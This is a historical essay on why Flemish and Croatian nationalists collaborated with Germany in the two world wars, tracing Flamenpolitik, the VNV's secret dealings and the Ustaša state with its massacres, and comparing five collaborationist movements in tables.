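The Flemings had good reason to complain in 1914. Belgium's founders had made French the language of administration throughout the country in 1830, and an 1898 law that gave Dutch equal status had little practical effect. In 1911 three members of parliament, a Catholic, a Socialist and a Liberal, jointly proposed that the University of Ghent teach partly in Dutch. French speakers blocked the plan, arguing that Dutch was unsuitable for higher education. Yet when Germany invaded, only a small group in Ghent,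 inspired by a Dutch clergyman, turned against Belgium, according to Bouveroux's *The Political Expression of Flemish Nationalism*.

German nationalists had long been interested in Flanders. In 1869 the Prussian statistician Richard Böckh counted the Flemings as Germans and warned that they might become "Belgium's Ireland". The All-German League, a pressure group with about 22,000 members in the early twentieth century, described the Flemings as a related people in need of rescue. The German chancellor adopted part of this programme in 1914, mainly because he hoped Belgium would fall apart.

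The Germans gave money and supplies to Flemings who wanted to break with Belgium. In October 1916 the governor-general, Moritz von Bissing, reopened the University of Ghent as an entirely Dutch-speaking institution, which went further than the 1911 proposal. The occupiers then set up a Council of Flanders with a separatist majority and, on Berlin's initiative, announced the complete administrative separation of Flanders from Wallonia. Flemings who took part called themselves activists, which is confusing because the term is also used for Sudeten Germans who cooperated with their own state.

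Dalle Mulle concludes that Flamenpolitik created the activist movement. The timing supports this. Flemings had the same complaints in 1913 as in 1916, but in 1916 the German occupiers were offering to satisfy them. Still, the offer of the university was effective only because Flemings had been asking for it for years, and even then few joined the activists. The moderate leaders refused to have their programme imposed with German bayonets, as the historian Lode Wils puts it.

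A Flemish movement also formed on the Belgian side of the front, which complicates the view that occupiers make their own allies. The Belgian army held a strip of land behind the river IJzer, where many Flemish soldiers served under officers who knew little or no Dutch. Educated Catholic soldiers formed cultural associations and complained. The high command punished them, and by 1917 their Front Movement was operating in secret. On 11 July it published an open letter to King Albert demanding a Flemish administration in Flanders, and in October it called for self-government.

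No German officer controlled these men, so Belgian policy could produce radicals by itself. Dalle Mulle thinks that Flamenpolitik nonetheless pushed the Front Movement further, and the soldiers knew what the Germans were doing in Ghent. The comparison also supports Kalyvas, because Flemings on both sides of the front were angry about language, but only those in the occupied zone could act on that anger by taking a post from the Germans. Those in the Belgian army mostly wrote letters and finished the war among the victors.

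### Exile and prosecution after 1918

After Germany's defeat, most of the activists fled to the Netherlands or Germany. Belgian courts sentenced others severely, and the public treated them as traitors. The government immediately made the University of Ghent French-speaking again. King Albert had promised the Flemings equality "in law and in fact" in October 1916, but after the war he told his ministers to reject both a Dutch-speaking university at Ghent and Dutch-speaking army units.

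Leaders of the Front Movement founded the Front Party, which won five seats in parliament. It sympathised openly with the activists but at first wanted self-government within Belgium. The exiles called instead for separation and closer union with the Netherlands in their journal, *Vlaanderen*, and many of them preferred authoritarian government. They gained influence over the Front Party through its Catholic members in West Flanders, and Mussolini's success in Italy after 1922 made their ideas more attractive.

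August Borms, an activist whom the Belgians had imprisoned, won a by-election from his cell in 1928. The Catholics and Socialists did not run candidates, so the result exaggerated his support, but it shocked the country. Flemish nationalists compared Borms to Tomáš Masaryk, another man who had worked with his country's enemies in wartime, and were still doing so in 1937, when parliament was debating an amnesty.

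Exile and prosecution probably hardened the movement. They kept its most committed members away from moderate colleagues and gave it a martyr and a new grievance. But people who had worked with an occupier were probably more radical than other Flemings to begin with, and nobody can know what they would have done after a general pardon.

From 1921 the German government watched Flemish politics without intervening, and only private nationalists kept up the old contacts. Anti-Belgian nationalism therefore survived for more than a decade without state support. Dalle Mulle notes that Flamenpolitik had, from the start, the advantage for Germany that it would leave Belgium divided even if Germany was defeated.

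### Belgium grants the language demands

Most of Belgium's concessions on language came in the early 1930s. The University of Ghent became Dutch-speaking in 1930, and over the next few years parliament made official language depend on territory, with exceptions for Brussels, the language border and the German-speaking district of Eupen-Malmedy.

Radical nationalism grew during these reforms, which fits poorly with the grievance view that unequal treatment of Dutch was its main cause. Staf De Clercq founded the Flemish National Union (VNV) in October 1933, in the middle of the reforms, and in 1936 it doubled its seats in parliament to sixteen. In its 1935 manifesto, the party dismissed the moderates' programme as the sort of arrangement that other countries made for national minorities.

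One reply is that the concessions came too late. Germany gave the Flemings their first Dutch-speaking university during the war, and Belgium took it away and did not provide another for more than a decade. By 1930 the radicals had their own parties, newspapers and heroes, and grievances that no language law addressed, such as the treatment of the activists. The VNV also kept complaining about language in the army until 1940.

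Another reply is that the concessions worked on the people they were meant for. In the early 1920s the faction of Frans van Cauwelaert, the leading moderate, could rally about forty members of parliament, or 40 to 50 per cent of those elected in Flanders. The VNV never came near that share. But Van Cauwelaert and his allies had already refused to work with Germany in the First World War, when Belgium had given them only promises, so the reforms cannot have been the original reason for their loyalty. The reforms may still have kept the moderates' voters loyal.

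The replies support part of the grievance view, since concessions can limit how many people a radical movement attracts without changing its leaders' minds. Even the VNV's voters were not all separatists. Bouveroux writes that most of the party's members did not support its official aim of uniting Flanders with the Netherlands and were far less extreme than its leaders.

### De Clercq's secret dealings

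The Netherlands had no interest in such a union, so the VNV's leaders looked to Germany, whose government began discreetly approaching Flemish radicals after 1933. The most detailed account, the historian Bruno De Wever's study of the VNV, *Greep naar de macht* ("Grab for power", 1994), shows that the Flemish side now often took the initiative.

De Clercq travelled secretly to Germany shortly before his party's congress in June 1937. He wanted the propaganda ministry to send its support for the newspaper *Volk en Staat* ("People and State") directly to him instead of to the editor, Herman Van Puymbrouck. Van Puymbrouck ardently admired the Nazis, and his uncritical reports on their conflict with the Catholic Church were losing the party sympathy among Catholics. De Clercq had to persuade the Germans that he would look after their interests as well as Van Puymbrouck did. The ministry's monthly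 payments began that September.

On 27 June De Clercq published an article condemning the Nazi campaign against the Church as an attack on Catholicism itself. Many party members were relieved. De Wever finds that De Clercq had acted in advance to protect his standing with his German contacts, and that the party printed only 825 copies of the article as a pamphlet.

Germany had little use for an open ally at this stage. Belgium had declared itself neutral in 1936, which suited Hitler, and he refused to support the Flemish movement publicly in case it damaged relations. The VNV was useful to Germany because it protested whenever Belgium seemed to move closer to France. De Clercq meanwhile built up a secret network of party members in the Belgian army, and in the months before the invasion he was meeting Fritz Scheuermann, a German officer who worked for the Abwehr.

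Not all the other VNV leaders wanted an alliance. In October 1938, after the Munich agreement, Hendrik Borginon, who led the party's group in the lower house, argued in a speech that Belgium now had more to fear from Germany than from France. He wanted the Flemish nationalists to give up authoritarian politics and accept a federal Belgium. De Clercq played down the speech, and Borginon resigned as group leader within weeks but stayed in the party.

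In September 1939 De Clercq asked his senior officials what the party should do if various countries invaded. De Wever found only four replies. Reimond Tollenaere, the propaganda chief, wrote that he was betting on Germany and that the Flemings should profit from the war as the Czechs had in 1916. The other three thought that the VNV should oppose a German invasion, though Jeroom Leuridan was much keener to resist a British or French one. Four replies cannot represent the whole leadership, but they show that some men who later collaborated had not planned to, or did not want to say so in writing.

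### The summer of 1940

Germany invaded on 10 May 1940. Four days later most of the VNV's leaders met in the parliament building in Brussels and adopted the slogan "no second activism". One participant testified after the war that they did so unanimously and without debate. De Clercq attended, but Tollenaere was absent because the Belgian police had arrested him.

By the end of the month De Clercq was working with the Abwehr to place trusted men in factories and on the railways to prevent sabotage. An official of the party's labour organisation later reported putting 700 Flemish nationalist workers in key railway posts from 3 June. That day De Clercq met the German military commander, Alexander von Falkenhausen, and the head of his administration, Eggert Reeder. They promised him nothing for Flanders, but he offered the services of 30,000 male members and pointed out that the VNV had promised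 its help before the fighting started.

De Wever suggests that De Clercq either deceived his colleagues on 14 May or changed his mind soon afterwards. After that date, the Belgian army surrendered, the king stayed in the country while his government fled, and many Belgians expected Germany to dominate Europe for a long time. But De Clercq's earlier dealings make it hard to believe that he had ever ruled out collaboration.

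The party's members were also in a hurry to collaborate. Some in the province of Limburg had already taken over local offices with German help. Hendrik Elias, who later succeeded De Clercq, recalled that most members regarded collaboration as natural, partly because the other parties had been calling them German agents for years. After the war, Elias had a motive to describe the leaders as following the members, and De Wever concludes that both were willing from the start.

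In 1914 Germany had to create a Flemish separatist movement almost from nothing, but in 1940 one already existed with an established membership. This counts against a simple version of the view that occupiers make their own allies. Germany's choices mattered more for which collaborators gained power and which goals they were allowed to pursue.

Several groups were competing for German favour. Other Flemish nationalists were circulating their own plans for union with the Netherlands, and politicians close to the king were sounding out moderate members of the VNV about an authoritarian government for an undivided Belgium. That September, Elias told the king's secretary that the party could accept such a Belgium as a last resort. De Clercq wanted to prevent this, and De Wever suspects that he boasted to the Germans about his army network because no Belgian government could easily include him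 once he had admitted to undermining the Belgian army. De Clercq's report to the German high command dated the party's full cooperation with the Abwehr to 1934. De Wever considers the report exaggerated at the very least, so it is better evidence of De Clercq's fear of rivals than of what he did in the 1930s.

Reeder let *Volk en Staat* reappear on 12 June but, while he considered how useful the VNV might be, did not allow the party to operate openly until late July. The military administration accepted the VNV as a partner only after the party had set aside its plan for a Greater Netherlands. The table compares De Clercq's demands with the German response. It draws on De Wever for the summer of 1940 and Dalle Mulle for the later dates.

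| Date | What De Clercq wanted or declared | German response |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 1940 | An independent Flanders, including Brussels and part of northern France, as a step towards union with the Netherlands; Walloons to move to France or accept Flemish colonists | No promise about the future of Flanders |
| 11 July 1940 | Union with the Netherlands, with the Walloons deciding their own future | The military administration barred the statement from the party's newspaper |
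| 10 November 1940 | Full collaboration, with borders left until after the war and trust in Hitler | Favoured treatment for the VNV, but support for its rivals as well |
| September 1941 | A Nazi order in which the Dutch-speaking peoples would keep their national identity, and no cooperation with groups that wanted annexation | Those groups carried on |

De Clercq's pledge of November 1940 was badly timed. Britain was still fighting, food was short, and Belgians had begun to turn against the occupation. The day after the pledge, anti-German incidents broke out in several places. The German army controlled Belgium as firmly in November as in June, so territorial control cannot explain why the public and the VNV moved in opposite directions. Ordinary Belgians seem to have responded to hunger and to the chance that the Germans would not stay. De Clercq had already offered the Germans everything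 and was more worried about losing his place to a rival.

### Whether the occupier taught the VNV its ideology

Germany did not have to convert the VNV to National Socialism. In the summer of 1940 the party drafted a programme under the name "National Socialist Movement for Flanders", which denied citizenship to Jews and required those who had arrived since the First World War to leave at once. The military administration at first forbade De Clercq to call the VNV National Socialist. It soon gave way but still refused to let the party change its name. De Wever found no trace of protest within the VNV against the racist and totalitarian parts of the new doctrine. He concludes that fascist ideas must have been well established in the party before the war.

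This is strong evidence for the ideological explanation, and it makes Flanders look more like Brittany than the occupier view would suggest. Elias later maintained that the VNV had fought for the survival of the Flemish people, not for a new political order. Its members seem to have cared more about the nation than about doctrine, since they protested when Germany threatened Flemish independence but not when it persecuted Jews. But the party's newspaper defended Nazi racial laws, so it is hard to argue that its ideology was a formality.

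### The Flemish SS and DeVlag

In the autumn of 1940 the SS set up a Flemish branch, and German officials began to support the German–Flemish Working Community, or DeVlag. Both organizations wanted Flanders to join Germany. The Flemish SS newspaper told its readers that they were as German as the Bavarians.

The leader of DeVlag, Jef van de Wiele, is the best example of how an occupier can shape its allies' aims. In the summer of 1940 he was organising meetings of prominent Flemings in support of union with the Netherlands. The Germans then made that cause hopeless and rewarded people who wanted annexation, and Van de Wiele became their leading spokesman. Elias told Reeder in May 1943 that DeVlag had not grown from Flemish soil and was the product of deliberate German policy. Although Elias was complaining about a competitor, Kalyvas's account of collaboration driven by demand does fit DeVlag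 better than it fits the VNV.

The Germans, like the Flemings, were divided. Reeder wanted Belgium to run smoothly and found the VNV useful for this, while the SS wanted soldiers and eventual annexation. In June 1943 Gottlob Berger, a senior SS officer, warned the SS leader, Heinrich Himmler, that Elias was building a private army out of Flemish guard units. De Wever finds that the German army was in fact steadily taking over the units on which the VNV hoped to rely.

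The competition helped keep the VNV cooperating with the Germans. In May 1941 De Clercq called the Flemish SS a weapon against his party, but he went on recruiting Flemings for the German forces. Elias took over after De Clercq's death in late 1942. During talks with the SS at Salzburg, he offered to resign and dissolve the VNV, but when the party survived the talks, he decided to carry on. He later explained that thousands of members were too deeply involved to turn back, that many would have gone over to DeVlag and the SS, and that no other power would negotiate with him.

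His last reason has some support. In December 1943 Jan Brans, the editor of *Volk en Staat*, met an agent of the exiled Belgian government in Spain, without the party's authority. Brans recalled that the agent offered lenient treatment if the VNV dissolved itself, withdrew its volunteers from the eastern front, publicly explained its decision and accepted Belgium. Elias does not mention these terms in his account, and they led to no agreement.

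Elias also claimed to have had a secret strategy. He said he had expected neither a complete German victory nor a complete defeat, and had wanted the VNV to be strong enough to seize power if a compromise peace left Belgium without an army. Gerard Romsee, the senior official who was supposedly his partner in this, told one researcher that they had never discussed it. De Wever considers the plan pure speculation and leaves open whether Elias invented it after the war to justify himself.

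By then the armed resistance was killing members of the VNV, whose earlier collaboration had made it a target, in parts of the country. Members now had a reason to stay close to the Germans whatever they thought of annexation, because they depended on them for protection. Kalyvas's point about violence therefore applies more clearly here than in 1940.

Hitler ordered the annexation of Flanders in July 1944. According to *Archives VNV (Vlaamsch Nationaal Verbond)*, a guide by the Belgian research centre CegeSoma, the VNV then lost its political power. About 15,000 Flemings left with the retreating German army a few weeks later. When the VNV's leaders arrived in Germany, they found that Hitler had made Van de Wiele leader of the Flemings and ordered him to recruit refugees for the Waffen-SS. Elias tried to obstruct the recruitment, and the Germans interned him.

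## What the invader and its allies got from each other: Croatia

Germany and Italy gave the Croatian nationalists a state in April 1941, before the fighting in Yugoslavia had ended, whereas Germany never offered the Flemish nationalists one. Croatia is therefore the best case for judging how much each side gained from these alliances.

The four explanations lead to different expectations. If a people sides with an invader because of grievances, the invader should gain their goodwill and find their country easier to hold. If the two sides are allied because they share an ideology, they should be able to rely on each other. But allies who depend on a powerful backer, or owe their position to the occupier, may have little support at home and no way to make the invader keep its word.

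### Croats in Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia was formed in December 1918 from Serbia, Montenegro and the South Slav lands of Austria-Hungary. It had a Serbian king and a mostly Serbian army command. Most Croats voted for the Croatian Peasant Party, which wanted self-government. In June 1928 a deputy from a Serb party shot the Peasant Party's leader, Stjepan Radić, in parliament, and Radić died that August. In January 1929 King Alexander suspended the constitution and ruled as a dictator.

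Ante Pavelić, a lawyer and deputy for a small nationalist party, went abroad and founded the Ustaša, whose name means "insurgent". Mussolini, who wanted Yugoslavia's Adriatic coast, gave him shelter. In October 1934 the Ustaša and a Macedonian revolutionary organisation had King Alexander murdered in Marseille. The murder made the Ustaša famous, but Italy then restricted the exiles' activities. *Der kroatische Ustascha-Staat 1941-1945* (Hory and Broszat, 1964), a history based mainly on German files, describes the movement as politically insignificant until 1941.

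Vladko Maček, Radić's successor, preferred to bargain with the Yugoslav government. In August 1939 he and the prime minister, Dragiša Cvetković, agreed to create a self-governing Croatian province with its own administration and police. Maček became deputy prime minister. The agreement did not satisfy separatists, but it gave the largest Croatian party something to lose if Yugoslavia fell.

### Maček's refusal

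Yugoslavia joined the German alliance on 25 March 1941. Maček supported this as the surest way to stay out of the war. Two days later Serbian officers overthrew the government, and Hitler decided to destroy the country.

The Germans wanted a Croatian partner and looked first to Maček, whose party had its own guard units and the support of most of the Croatian countryside. On 31 March Ribbentrop instructed his consul in Zagreb to tell Maček and other Croatian leaders that Germany would provide for an independent Croatia if Yugoslavia collapsed. Maček hesitated. On 2 April the consul reported that Maček had decided to break with Belgrade, but the same day the new government largely accepted his terms. When a Nazi party official, Walter Malletke, visited him on 3 April, Maček flatly refused to discuss an independent Croatia. He rejoined the government as deputy prime minister.

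Jenne's bargaining theory partly fits the Croatian case, because Maček won concessions from Belgrade while Germany was courting him. But he used the German offer to get better terms inside Yugoslavia and then rejected the offer.

Ribbentrop's envoy, the SS officer Edmund Veesenmayer, now turned to a group of radical nationalists around Slavko Kvaternik, a former Austro-Hungarian colonel. They told him that arrests, flight and conscription had thinned their ranks, that they had too few weapons to act, and that only a German invasion would help. Germany attacked on 6 April. Many Croatian soldiers deserted, but the nationalists in Zagreb still did not dare to revolt.

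On the afternoon of 10 April, with German tanks about to enter Zagreb, Veesenmayer urged Kvaternik to act. He also visited Maček, who signed an appeal asking Croats to obey the new government and work with it. Zagreb radio broadcast the appeal and Kvaternik's proclamation of an Independent State of Croatia at 5.45 p.m. Maček had refused to lead the state, but his appeal helped it take over the administration his party had controlled. Veesenmayer assured Berlin that he had made no commitment about what Croatian "freedom" would mean.

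Hory and Broszat argue that Germany could hardly have found better partners, because its plan to abolish Yugoslavia would appeal only to equally ruthless Croats, who were unlikely to create a stable order. Maček's conduct supports this, since he was willing to negotiate with Berlin about almost anything except the end of Yugoslavia. Viktor von Heeren, until recently the German minister in Belgrade, had warned in a memorandum on 3 April that a brutal attack would alienate even the Croats. A senior colleague advised against showing it to Ribbentrop.

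### Dalmatia

Pavelić was still in Italy when Kvaternik proclaimed the state in his name. He had a private army of about 300 men in Italian uniforms. Mussolini hurried him to the border, and by the evening of 13 April he had reached Karlovac, south-west of Zagreb. An Italian diplomat, Filippo Anfuso, arrived the next day to settle the terms of recognition. Pavelić had to send Mussolini a telegram promising that the new frontiers would respect Italian rights in Dalmatia, the strip of coast that Italy had wanted for decades. Germany and Italy then recognised the state, and Pavelić entered Zagreb that night.

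Pavelić hoped to delay ceding territory in Dalmatia to Italy. He told German diplomats that time was on Croatia's side and that his followers in Dalmatia should be ready to wait two years. He also tried to use Germany against Italy. Edmund Glaise von Horstenau, the German general in Zagreb, supported him and warned Hitler that a Croatian state could not survive without Dalmatia. Hitler was sympathetic but would not quarrel with Mussolini over it. The German foreign ministry told its new minister in Zagreb, Siegfried Kasche, to stay out of the dispute, because if Germany had to arbitrate, it would always have to decide for Italy.

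On 25 April the Italian foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, let Pavelić choose whether Italy would take the whole coast, or take the islands and the most important stretches and bind Croatia to itself by treaty. The Croats produced statistics to show that Dalmatia's population was not Italian. In the treaties of Rome, signed on 18 May, Italy took most of the islands, the coast from Zadar to Split and the Bay of Kotor. About 280,000 Croats and 5,000 Italians lived in these areas. Croatia also gave up having a navy and offered its crown to an Italian duke, who never came to claim it.

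Three days later Glaise reported that the news had been devastating throughout Croatia. Older people were turning back to Maček, and students to a small Nazi party. The government, which had come to power as the champion of Croatian independence, had lost much of its support within six weeks.

### The commitment problem

Before a war, an invader may need local help, and potential allies can demand a lot in return because they can still make peace with their own government. After the invader wins, its army is in the country and other would-be partners come forward. The ally now needs the invader's protection, because its old government would treat it as a traitor if it returned. Although both sides may have been sincere when they made their promises, the invader now has little reason to keep its own.

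The reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that keeping a promise costs the invader $C$. The ally's future help is worth $V$ more than that of the next-best partner, and $q$ is the chance that the ally will stop helping if the invader breaks its word. The invader gains by keeping the promise only if

$$qV > C.$$

In an invented example, an invader must give up something worth 30 to keep its promise to an ally. Before the war, the ally's help is worth 100 because it can split the enemy's army, and the ally has a 50% chance of leaving if cheated. Breaking the promise would therefore lose the invader 50 on average, so the promise is worth keeping. After victory, the ally's help is worth only 40 and the chance of its leaving has fallen to 10%. The expected loss is now only 4, so the invader breaks the promise, even if it made the promise in good faith.

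An ally who foresees this should ask for its reward in advance. The invader can supply weapons and money early, but it usually cannot grant a state or a new frontier until it has conquered the territory. The movements that wanted the most from Germany therefore had to take the greatest risk of not getting it.

Pavelić had almost no leverage even at the start. The Ustaša had done little to defeat Yugoslavia, Kvaternik was ready to govern in his place, and a Yugoslav court had sentenced Pavelić to death in 1929. Supporting him over Dalmatia would have put Hitler in a dispute with Italy, Germany's main ally. Italy technically broke no promise when it took the coast, because it had made Pavelić concede its claim before recognising his state.

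On 17 April the German high command told the Italians that no occupation troops would stay in Croatia, because it was an independent state. Within a week, after Italy had offered to send its own troops instead, Hitler decided to keep German forces there and fixed a permanent line between a German and an Italian zone, without giving the Croats a say in either decision.

Italy's surrender in September 1943 gave Pavelić another chance, and he declared Dalmatia Croatian. But Germany was still strong enough to decide how much of this gain he could keep, and it limited the Ustaša's influence on the coast.

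Mlakar explains in *Ideological Basis of Collaboration in Europe During World War II* that political collaboration was a mixed blessing for the Nazis because it implied a partnership and future obligations. Germany mostly avoided this problem by promising as little as possible. Even committed allies noticed this. In December 1944, Léon Degrelle, who led the main pro-German movement among Belgium's French speakers, asked a Nazi gathering in Vienna what they were all fighting for, and nobody answered.

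### What Germany gained at first

At first, the alliance seemed to require little of Germany. The proclamation of Croatian independence helped bring Hungary into the invasion, although Hungary had only recently ratified a treaty of friendship with Yugoslavia. The Hungarian government had told Berlin that it needed an excuse to attack and that such a proclamation would do, because Hungary could then say that Yugoslavia no longer existed. Hungarian troops moved in on 11 April.

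On 16 May Croatia signed an economic agreement that let German firms exploit its raw materials and export minerals and oil without limit. It also agreed to pay for the German troops on its soil. Later it let Germany recruit Croatian workers and allowed members of its German minority to do their military service in the Waffen-SS. Mussolini complained in June that the Germans were taking everything and leaving Italy a heap of bones.

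Above all, the German army hoped to free its own troops for use elsewhere, so it planned to raise several Croatian divisions as a kind of police army. Most of the German troops soon left for the invasion of the Soviet Union. About 7,500 remained as occupation soldiers, according to Korb's *Wehrmacht i ustaški pokolji*, a study of how the German army dealt with Ustaša massacres.

### The killing of Serbs, Jews and Roma

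The new state, which also included all of Bosnia and Herzegovina, had about six million people. Barely more than half were Catholic Croats, and nearly two million were Orthodox Serbs. The Ustaša wanted a Croatian nation state and set out to create one by expelling, forcibly converting and killing the Serbs. It also passed racial laws against Jews and murdered Jews and Roma.

The massacres began within weeks. On 27 April about 30 Ustaša paramilitaries shot some 200 Serb peasants at Gudovac, near Bjelovar. The local German commander, Lieutenant Hanusch, had the bodies exhumed and about 40 suspects arrested. Mladen Lorković, soon to be Croatia's foreign minister, went to see Kasche and got the suspects released. Korb considers this a disastrous precedent, because the Ustaša learned from it that one German office could overrule another.

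In June German and Croatian officials agreed to deport up to 200,000 Serbs to occupied Serbia. Korb finds that officials in the former self-governing province of 1939 generally tried to do this without killing, while paramilitary bands controlled much of the newly acquired territory and murdered whole villages. The distinction is useful but rough, since Gudovac and Glina both lay in the old province. According to a report by the SS security service, Ustaša men killed about 500 Serbs in Glina that summer, then promised safety to peasants hiding in the woods if they became Catholics. About 250 came to the church to be baptised, and the Ustaša murdered them there.

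The US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that the Croatian authorities killed between 320,000 and 340,000 Serbs. In the 1980s, the demographers Bogoljub Kočović and Vladimir Žerjavić reached similar totals for Serb deaths in the state from all causes, so the museum's range probably includes Serbs killed by the Germans and others who died in battle or of disease. More than 30,000 of the state's roughly 40,000 Jews died, some of them at Auschwitz after deportation. The Ustaša also killed nearly all the Roma, about 25,000 people.

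The museum estimates that between 77,000 and 99,000 people died at Jasenovac, the largest camp. In 1964, Hory and Broszat mentioned a figure of 200,000 but doubted that anyone could prove it.

### From massacre to uprising

On 10 July 1941 Heribert Troll-Obergfell, a diplomat at the German legation in Zagreb, predicted that the deportations and atrocities would cause unrest wherever Serbs lived. A month later he reported from the area around Sarajevo that German commanders and level-headed Croats blamed the revolt there largely on the Ustaša.

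The Archives of Vojvodina's *Report of March 26, 1942 on the Situation in Western Bosnia*, an account by a Serb witness, describes the killings and revolts further west. The killings began in the spring, and many Serbs still hoped that the German army would take over and protect them. Serbs at Drvar rebelled around the start of August, after a week in which the Ustaša had burned churches and killed several hundred people. Those at Grahovo rose after learning that the Ustaša meant to kill the district's leading Serbs, and once in control they found the order and a list of those to be killed. Communists then took over the leadership at Drvar, but local nationalists drove them out of Grahovo. In Livno, where Serbs were a small minority and nobody had rebelled, the report puts the dead in the town and district at 4,000 to 5,000.

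The witness had lost 34 relatives and hated the communists, so the account of who led the uprisings may be biased. But its order of events matches the German reports.

German officers were soon saying the same. Höffner wrote in *Captain Höffner Reports to the Office of the German General in Zagreb* in November 1941 that the mass killing of unarmed Serbs was the sole cause of the uprising. He complained that the regular Croatian army did most of the fighting, while the Ustaša militia avoided danger and sometimes left its positions at night without telling the troops beside it. He thought the state might collapse overnight. The Archives of Vojvodina's *Report of the Commissioner to the SS Captain Rexeisen* warned in January 1942 that the Ustaša was driving its state towards economic and political catastrophe. That spring General Paul Bader, the German commander in Serbia, concluded that eastern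 Bosnia would not have rebelled if the Ustaša had given Serbs a share in government.

These officers had reasons to blame others. Bader wanted to keep Serbia quiet, and Glaise disliked Kasche's indulgence towards Pavelić. German troops were themselves burning villages and shooting hostages. *Wehrmacht Perceptions of Mass Violence in Croatia, 1941–1942* attributes this double standard to the army's belief that only its own strategy was the correct way to wage a modern war, which made its own killing seem justified but not the Ustaša's.

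Höffner also goes too far in writing "solely". Serbs rose against the Germans in Serbia and the Italians in Montenegro, though the Ustaša ruled neither place. The communists had been waiting for a chance to fight since Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June. Some revolt in Bosnia was therefore likely under any occupation. But the Ustaša forced Serb villagers who would otherwise have stayed at home to fight or die. Refugees from its massacres also strengthened the revolt in Serbia.

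The occupiers had to send soldiers to deal with it. In the autumn of 1941, only months after Italy had guaranteed Pavelić's state, the Italian army disarmed the Ustaša in its own zone. It later supported some of the Serb nationalist fighters, known as Chetniks, who were at war with that state. The alliance was supposed to free German troops, but Germany had to use them in a large offensive around Mount Kozara in 1942 and two more against the communist Partisans in 1943.

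### Why Germany did not stop the Ustaša

Pavelić did not keep his promises either. In June 1941 he decreed the death penalty for irregular violence, but courts executed perpetrators in perhaps a dozen cases, and most of those executed were low-ranking men. In the spring of 1942 the Ustaša leaders promised to treat all law-abiding citizens equally. That August their police chief in Syrmia, Viktor Tomić, had hundreds of Serb prisoners shot. The German army had captured them and did not consider them Partisans. Thousands fled to the hills, and new Partisan groups formed within months.

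Germany did have some influence over Pavelić. In September 1942 Kasche, Glaise and the regional commander, General Alexander Löhr, agreed for once on what they wanted, and Pavelić then dismissed Tomić and Slavko Kvaternik, as well as the head of the security service and the commander of the concentration camps. Korb finds that the violence against Serbs decreased but did not end. On 22 October an Ustaša unit killed at least 360 villagers at Palančište in northern Bosnia.

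Germany could evidently have done much more, and sooner. Korb shows that its officials were divided among themselves, shared much of the Ustaša's contempt for Serbs, and defended Pavelić partly because the Italians were attacking him. Hitler would not let them remove Pavelić. Shared ideology made the alliance less useful to Germany because it led German officials to tolerate a policy that made enemies for Germany.

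### The five alliances compared

| Movement | What Germany had promised | What Germany gained | What the movement received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudeten German Party | No public promise; a private understanding with Hitler in March 1938 | Czechoslovakia's border regions without a war | Union with Germany after Munich; the party disappeared into the Nazi party |
| Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists | Nothing | Intelligence, two battalions and many policemen | No state; the arrest of Bandera and other leaders |
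| Breton National Party | Nothing | Propaganda, a way to put pressure on Vichy and a few dozen police auxiliaries | Money and newspapers; Germany abandoned the Breton state |
| Flemish National Union | Nothing | Officials, railway workers and soldiers | Local power, then the annexation of Flanders |
| Ustaša | An independent Croatia, first offered mainly to Maček | Raw materials, workers and a pretext for Hungary, but also a major revolt | A large state without much of its coast; power until May 1945 |

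Germany had promised most of these movements nothing, and they got what they wanted only where Germany wanted it too. Hitler intended to break up Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia anyway, so the Sudeten Germans got their annexation and the Ustaša its state. He wanted to settle Germans in Ukraine and keep France quiet, so the Ukrainian and Breton nationalists got far less than they had hoped for. How much a movement had helped Germany made little difference. The Ustaša got its state even though it contributed less to the conquest of Yugoslavia than the Ukrainian battalions did to the invasion of the Soviet Union.

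### When an unpopular ally still pays

The Breton nationalists were at least as unpopular as the Ustaša, but they caused Germany little trouble because it never let them govern. In Belgium, Flemish nationalists held many offices, but a German military administration supervised them and senior Belgian civil servants kept the country running. Mlakar notes that the Germans sometimes turned away small fascist groups and worked with people who had a larger following, as they did in Denmark. A small ally that guards railways, interprets at interrogations or supplies a pretext can be worth supporting even if its neighbours hate it.

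An allied movement becomes a burden when the occupier gives it power over people it wants to destroy and has too few soldiers to restrain it, as happened to Germany with the Ustaša in Croatia. The Ustaša were not to blame for the whole burden of the revolt, because German troops also faced an uprising in Serbia, which they ruled directly. The alliance added only the part of the Croatian revolt that a less murderous government would have avoided. Nobody can measure that part, but the German officers in Croatia thought it was most of the revolt.

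The timing helps explain why Germany accepted the bargain. Germany benefited in the spring of 1941, when Hitler wanted to destroy Yugoslavia and free his divisions for the invasion of the Soviet Union, and most of the problems arose later, after he had committed himself to Pavelić.

An unpopular ally is also useful to an occupier because it can hardly change sides. Italy changed sides in 1943 and Romania in August 1944. That same month Pavelić arrested Lorković, long the Germans' favourite among the Ustaša leaders, for plotting to bring Croatia over to the western Allies. Pavelić did not have that option and stayed with Germany until May 1945.

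## How many people followed, and why most did not

Germany first approached Vladko Maček's party, which most Croats had supported, but the Ustaša came to rule the country. An invader needs people who will act on a grievance, and there may be very few of them even when nearly everyone in the group shares it.

### The five movements in numbers

The Sudeten German figures are the most reliable. *On the Results of the Parliamentary Election in Czechoslovakia in 1935* (Tóth 2014) gives the official returns and the 1930 census total of 3,231,688 Germans, and Smelser found the membership figure in the party's own records. For the Bretons, Yannick Botrel told Raynaudon-Kerzerho that his list of 66 members of the Bezen Perrot might be incomplete. Most of the other figures are rough estimates, and those for secret organisations show only the order of magnitude. Unless marked otherwise in the table,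 percentages are shares of the whole population, including children.

| Movement and population | Votes | Membership | Armed volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudeten German Party; 3.2 million Germans | 1,249,530 in 1935, equal to 39% of all Germans (Tóth) | 1,347,903 in mid-1938, or 40–45% (Smelser) | Perhaps 35,000 in September 1938, or 1% |
| OUN; 5 million Ukrainians in Poland | Did not contest elections | About 20,000 in 1939, or 0.4% | About 80,000 applicants to the Galicia Division in 1943, or 2–3% of Galicia's Ukrainians; the SS took far fewer |
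| Flemish National Union; about 4.5 million Flemings | About 15% of the Flemish vote in 1939 | 30,000 men in June 1940 by De Clercq's own claim, or 0.7%; more later | Roughly 10,000 on the eastern front, or 0.2% |
| Breton National Party; about 3 million Bretons | Negligible | At most a few thousand, or 0.1% | At least 66 in the Bezen Perrot, or 0.002% |
| Ustaša; just over 3 million Croats | None, as an illegal movement led from exile | At most a few thousand before April 1941, or 0.1% | Tens of thousands in its militia once it governed, or about 1% |

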